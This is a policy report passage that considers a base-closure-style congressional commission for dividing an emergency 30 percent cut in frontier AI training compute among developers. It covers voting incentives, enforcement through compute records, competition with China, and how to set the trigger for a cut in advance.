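A declaration of emergency meets the conditions least well. Legislators would have to agree that the danger is real, which is the point they dispute most. A declaration imposes no losses by itself, so it is uncertain who would eventually lose, although frontier developers can guess that they would. The commission would make one broad judgment rather than choose from a list of similar items. Its experts could establish what an AI system had done but would struggle to predict what it would do next. The president would also control much of the intelligence behind the decision, and could speed up or delay the decision.

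Shutting down one model is easier to agree on, at least once the model has visibly hurt someone. The losses fall mainly on one developer, but everyone knows which one by the time anyone proposes the order. The task is narrow, though the commission would have nothing to rank with only one model. Investigators can check the data if the developer cooperates. The executive would choose the target under both the AI Kill Switch Act and its existing export-control powers. The procedure is also far too slow for this decision, so an official would have to suspend the model at once, and a commission could only confirm or end the suspension afterward.

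A halt to all training above a certain size divides legislators more, because it restricts companies that have done nothing wrong. Those companies already know it would affect them, and the losses could spread through the economy. The cutoff is also hard to choose, because experts can measure the size of a training run but cannot say at what size a model becomes dangerous. The European Union applies extra rules to models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out that regulators must either cope with the growing number or keep raising the threshold. Each increase would reopen the argument about how much risk to accept. An administration would find it harder to aim a general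 rule at one company, though it could set the cutoff just above a favored developer's next model.

Dividing an agreed cut in computing power among companies fits the procedure best, because Congress settles the most disputed questions before the commission starts. The companies know that they will lose something but not how much. The commission can count units of computing power, and auditors could check the companies' records if the law required the companies to hand them over. If the commission draws up the list of cuts itself, the executive branch has less chance to influence it than the Pentagon had with base closures.

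### How doubt changes the vote

The voting example from the base-closure rounds can show how much a disputed threat matters. Suppose 200 of the 435 House districts depend on an AI company or a data center, and an emergency measure will cost 20 of them 100 units each. If the threat is real, every district gains 20 units from the measure. A representative from one of the 200 districts faces a one-in-ten chance of the loss, so the expected cost is 10 units. If that representative thinks the threat is real with probability q, the expected benefit is 20q, and the procedure is worth 20q − 10.

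| What changes | Condition that fails | Value to a district at risk | Support requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the threat is certain) | None | 10 | Nothing more |
| The threat is real with probability q | Agreed goal | 20q − 10 | q above 0.5 |
| The halt also costs every district 5 units through jobs and markets | Local losses | 20q − 15 | q above 0.75 |
| Everyone knows the losers beforehand (without the 5-unit cost) | Veil of ignorance | 20q − 100 for each loser | Impossible |

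The last row is negative even when q is 1, so the losers oppose the procedure from the start.

These thresholds apply only to the districts that might lose. The other 235 gain whenever q is above zero, or above 0.25 if the halt takes 5 units from every district. They form a majority by themselves, so the House could create the commission even if its members were only mildly worried. Protecting the result would be harder, because once the 20 losers know who they are, they stand to lose 2,000 − 400q units between them. To overturn the measure they need 198 more votes, and they would have to compensate each of those districts for at least the 20q units it would give up, or 3,960q in all. They could not do this when q is 1, but they could when q is below about 0.46, or below about 0.71 if every district also loses the 5 units.

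Trusted experts would affect the vote by changing q. If a finding raised representatives' q from 0.4 to 0.8, those with districts at risk would switch from opposing the procedure to supporting it, even with the wider cost. A finding that half of them distrusted would raise q only for the other half.

The results also depend heavily on the figure of 20 units. If the measure would prevent a catastrophe that would do 200 units of harm to each district, a district at risk gains from the procedure whenever q is above 0.05, and even a certain loser gains when q is above 0.5. A legislator can therefore sensibly support a halt while thinking the threat unlikely. But this makes agreement harder in another way, because members can disagree about the size of the disaster as well as its probability. By contrast, people could see that a dairy farm at the Naval Academy was a waste of money without estimating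 a disaster.

### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a base-closure-style commission on AI, so the comparison and the design below are this report's own. Several proposals are similar in some respects.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, the former Commerce Department adviser Zoë Baird (2026) urges Congress to set up a bipartisan commission modeled partly on the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. It would have six months to make an initial report on the government's role, including what emergency action the government could take in the meantime. Its members would include AI developers and congressional committee leaders, whereas the base-closure commissions excluded sitting members of Congress. It is also meant to build agreement, which the base-closure commissions never had to do. It might therefore be a useful first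 step, but Congress would still have to pass its recommendations.

Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds proposed another advisory body in the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). It would have ten voting members and could subpoena witnesses, but it would study AI's effects on the economy, and it too could only recommend laws. Members of Congress had little faith in such arrangements when they debated base closures. The Cato Institute's *Would Congress Abdicate Its Responsibility by Empowering a BRAC-like Fiscal Commission?* quotes Representative Jon Kyl, who asked which of his colleagues believed that bases would close if Congress had to approve the closures.

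*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a private body that would ask who at each company can stop a frontier model, then publish a judgment on whether the answers hold up. To give an acceptable answer, a company would have to cite a stop that someone has carried out or independently tested, or acknowledge that nobody has done either. The body would not regulate companies or evaluate models, so it could expose a false claim that someone can stop a model, but it could not order anyone to stop one.

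*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) contrasts two company plans from June 2026. OpenAI wanted a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the evaluator missed the deadline. Anthropic suggested a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Both plans deal with models one at a time, so neither offers a way to divide a restriction among companies.

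### Sharing out a 30 percent cut

Suppose that after a serious incident, Congress votes to cut the computing power that frontier developers use for training by 30 percent for nine months. The commission has to decide which training runs will stop.

An equal cut, in which every developer switches off 30 percent of its chips, would not require a commission. Military bases did not offer this option, because the Pentagon could not sensibly have closed a tenth of each one. For AI, a commission is useful only if some developers should cut more than others, for example because one company monitors its models badly or is training a model with dangerous skills. Congress should therefore start with the equal cut, which could take effect within a week, and let the commission's list replace it later.

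Congress would also have to fix the amount in advance. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If developers' training capacity grew at that rate, they would recover from a 30 percent cut in less than four months. The 1991 base-closure timetable took at least 136 days from the Pentagon's list to the end of Congress's window. At the same growth rate, a 30 percent cut from the level at the end of those 136 days would leave companies with about 9 percent more computing power than they had at the start. The law should hold each company to 70 percent of the computing power it used in a period before the bill's introduction, so that no company could raise its limit by rushing to use more chips.

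By the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit together used computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its computing that year for research and training and the rest to serve users. If the other four did the same, the five used the equivalent of about 3.1 million H100s for research and training, and a 30 percent cut would idle about 920,000 of them. The figures for late 2026 would be much larger.

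These estimates are far too rough for assigning cuts. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone ranges from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100s, so the uncertainty about one company is slightly larger than the entire cut. The commission would need certified records. It could check many of them against cloud companies' billing records, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, and Epoch is unsure how much of that capacity goes to their frontier AI work. SpaceX runs its own data centers and rents some capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. For these three companies, the commission would have to send inspectors or require independent metering.

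Congress would also have to define "training". Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and training computing for experiments rather than the final runs that produce finished models. A cut that covered only final runs would miss most of this computing, and companies could relabel final runs as experiments. It is probably better to cover all research. That would also reduce safety work, but the commission could spare useful safety research when it drew up the list.

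For each run, the commission would consider what dangerous abilities the model might gain, how well the developer could detect and stop misbehavior, how useful the run was to safety or the public, and how much an interruption would damage it. Like the 1988 commission, it should compare similar things, such as one coding model with another, and explain its judgments. Congress should not add a rigid test like the six-year payback rule that kept Fort Monroe open. An exemption for runs that are expensive to interrupt, for instance, would protect the largest runs, which may well be the most dangerous.

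The timetable would be shorter than for bases, partly because the equal cut would already be in force.

| Step | Base closure in 1991 | A 30 percent training cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is a final list | Bases stay open | Every developer cuts 30 percent |
| Commission's review | 77 days, starting from the Pentagon's list | 49 days, starting from company and cloud records |
| President's decision on the whole list | 14 days | 7 days |
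| Congress's window to reject it | 45 days, with pauses | 21 days, without pauses |
| If Congress rejects the list | Bases stay open | The equal cut continues |
| How long the result lasts | No end date | Until nine months after the vote, unless Congress renews it |

The commission would spend its first two weeks collecting certified records, the next three having auditors check them, and the last two holding hearings on a draft list. It could hear companies' secrets in private. Epstein and O'Halloran note that the defense secretary had 15 days to accept or reject the first commission's list of well over 100 entries, so seven days should be enough to decide on a much shorter list.

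Congress would have to waive some normal procedures to keep to these dates. Mayer notes in his Cato Institute article that Congress exempted the base-closure commissions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments, and limited court review. Companies would have a good argument for some form of quick court review, since a factual mistake could cost them a lot of money. A court could correct such a mistake without suspending the rest of the list.

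Like a base-closure list, the training list would take effect by silent approval. A representative who defeated a base-closure list would save the local base, but a company that defeated the training list would still face the 30 percent cut. The company would therefore gain only if the list treated it worse than that cut. Companies that the list treated better would have reason to defend it. Congress could still repeal the entire cut, but only by passing a new law.

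### Where the cut differs from base closure

The commission would be choosing among training runs at only about five companies, so the all-or-nothing rule would protect it less. The base-closure lists had dozens of losers, and the rule stopped them from trading exemptions among themselves. Five companies could make fewer such trades, and each has far more money to fight the whole list. The commission would also have trouble finding comparable units. The 1988 commission began with more than 2,300 installations, while a category such as large coding models might contain one run from each of three companies.

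Unlike a shipyard, training can also move. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so if the commission closed a data center, the developer could often rent chips elsewhere. The limit therefore has to apply to each developer's total training, in every country and through every subsidiary or partner. This would also help prevent a repeat of Kelly and McClellan, since a developer could otherwise stop a listed run and restart it under another name.

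A few suppliers could help enforce the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their records would cover much of what a developer could rent. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's capacity to unnamed "Other" customers, and a company determined to evade the limit would look for suppliers among them.

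Foreign rivals are a stronger objection to an AI cut than they were to base closure. In the late 1980s the Cold War was easing, which made bases look less necessary. A training cut would come while Chinese developers were trying to catch up, and an American commission could not restrict them. But the United States has far more computing power than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Even if Congress cut all American AI computing by 30 percent, not only training, the American lead would fall from about seven to one to about five to one. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

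A lead this large makes a nine-month cut look tolerable, even though other factors besides computing power determine who has the best models and Chinese developers can also rent or smuggle chips. A cut that Congress kept renewing would be much riskier, especially if the limit stayed at the old level while China's capacity grew. Congress could reduce the risk by seeking a matching Chinese cut before any renewal, though it would need some way to verify China's compliance.

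The government can also reverse the cut, which is its other advantage over base closure. A developer that saves its progress can usually resume a training run later, although it loses time and may lose customers to rivals. Mistakes are therefore less serious, and a member of Congress who doubts the threat has less to fear from voting yes. But AI companies would also have a reason to keep lobbying, because they would gain from every week they could take off the cut, whereas a base's defenders had little left to save once the base had closed and its units had moved.

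Congress also controlled when to close bases. Mayer thinks Congress reduced the political damage by spreading the closures over four rounds and announcing three of the four lists outside election years. An AI emergency, by contrast, could easily happen a month before an election.

### Adopting the procedure before a crisis

An AI procedure would be easier to agree on before an incident. Epstein and O'Halloran describe the base-closure procedure as unpredictable in its results but "fair ex ante" (fair as seen beforehand). An AI procedure could be fair in the same sense if Congress adopted it before developers knew which of them would lose most.

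Suppose five developers of equal size are equally likely to cause the incident that leads to the cut. A total cut of 30 percent equals one and a half developers' worth of training. Before any incident, each developer expects to lose 30 percent on average, however the commission divides the cut. After one of them has a serious incident, the commission might stop all of that company's training and take the remaining half from the other four, at 12.5 percent each. That company now has a strong reason to fight the procedure, while the other four prefer the list to an equal cut of 30 percent. If Congress waited until then to design the procedure, all five would argue for whatever criteria suited them.

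Today's frontier developers know that they will share the burden of any cut, so there is little uncertainty about who would be affected. They still wouldn't know how the cut would be divided among them, which is the only thing this commission would decide. Uncertainty about who would be affected might grow if other companies reached the frontier.

The main objection is that nobody can define the trigger in advance. Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. Khan adds that loss of control has no accepted measure, and that OpenAI's plan attached several duties to "severe risk" without defining it. Cybersecurity is better understood but has had the same problem. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had not settled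 which incidents count. Companies would contest a vague AI trigger in court during the emergency, while a precise one might not match the next emergency.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) discusses the government's own use of AI. He argues that Congress cannot foresee every choice an AI system will require, but that a particular system is much easier to assess. He would therefore ban certain government uses by default and make the president seek approval from Congress for each one. That default would be a mistake for emergency measures, because a dangerous model would keep running if Congress did nothing. But his argument for judging particular cases is sound. A commission could decide whether a particular run was dangerous without a statutory definition that covered all future runs.

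Congress could also leave the trigger out. The base-closure laws did not need one, because Congress decided when to authorize each round. It could pass the AI commission's criteria, data rules and timetable now, along with the text of a short resolution that would start a cut. The resolution would have blanks for the size and length of the cut, and both chambers would have to vote on it within a few days of its introduction. Elected officials would then decide whether there is an emergency. They might fail to agree, or the president might veto the resolution, but a commission could not have produced that agreement either.

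This version might also avoid part of what happened to the Medicare payment board, because the commission would not exist until Congress voted for a cut, and opponents would have no idle body to campaign against. Congress would need to keep a list of qualified people who had already passed security checks, so that the president and party leaders could choose commissioners from it within days. The commission would also need current data, so Congress could require developers and cloud companies to certify their computing records every year, and GAO could check a sample.

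The licensed private evaluators that some bills propose could help with the safety criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require such a body to assess large developers every six months. It also finds that many of these bills acknowledge a lack of standards for judging either AI tools or the evaluators. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent. Whoever does the work should not publish a practice list of the runs that would stop first, because those who stood to lose would find out before Congress had any reason to vote for a cut.
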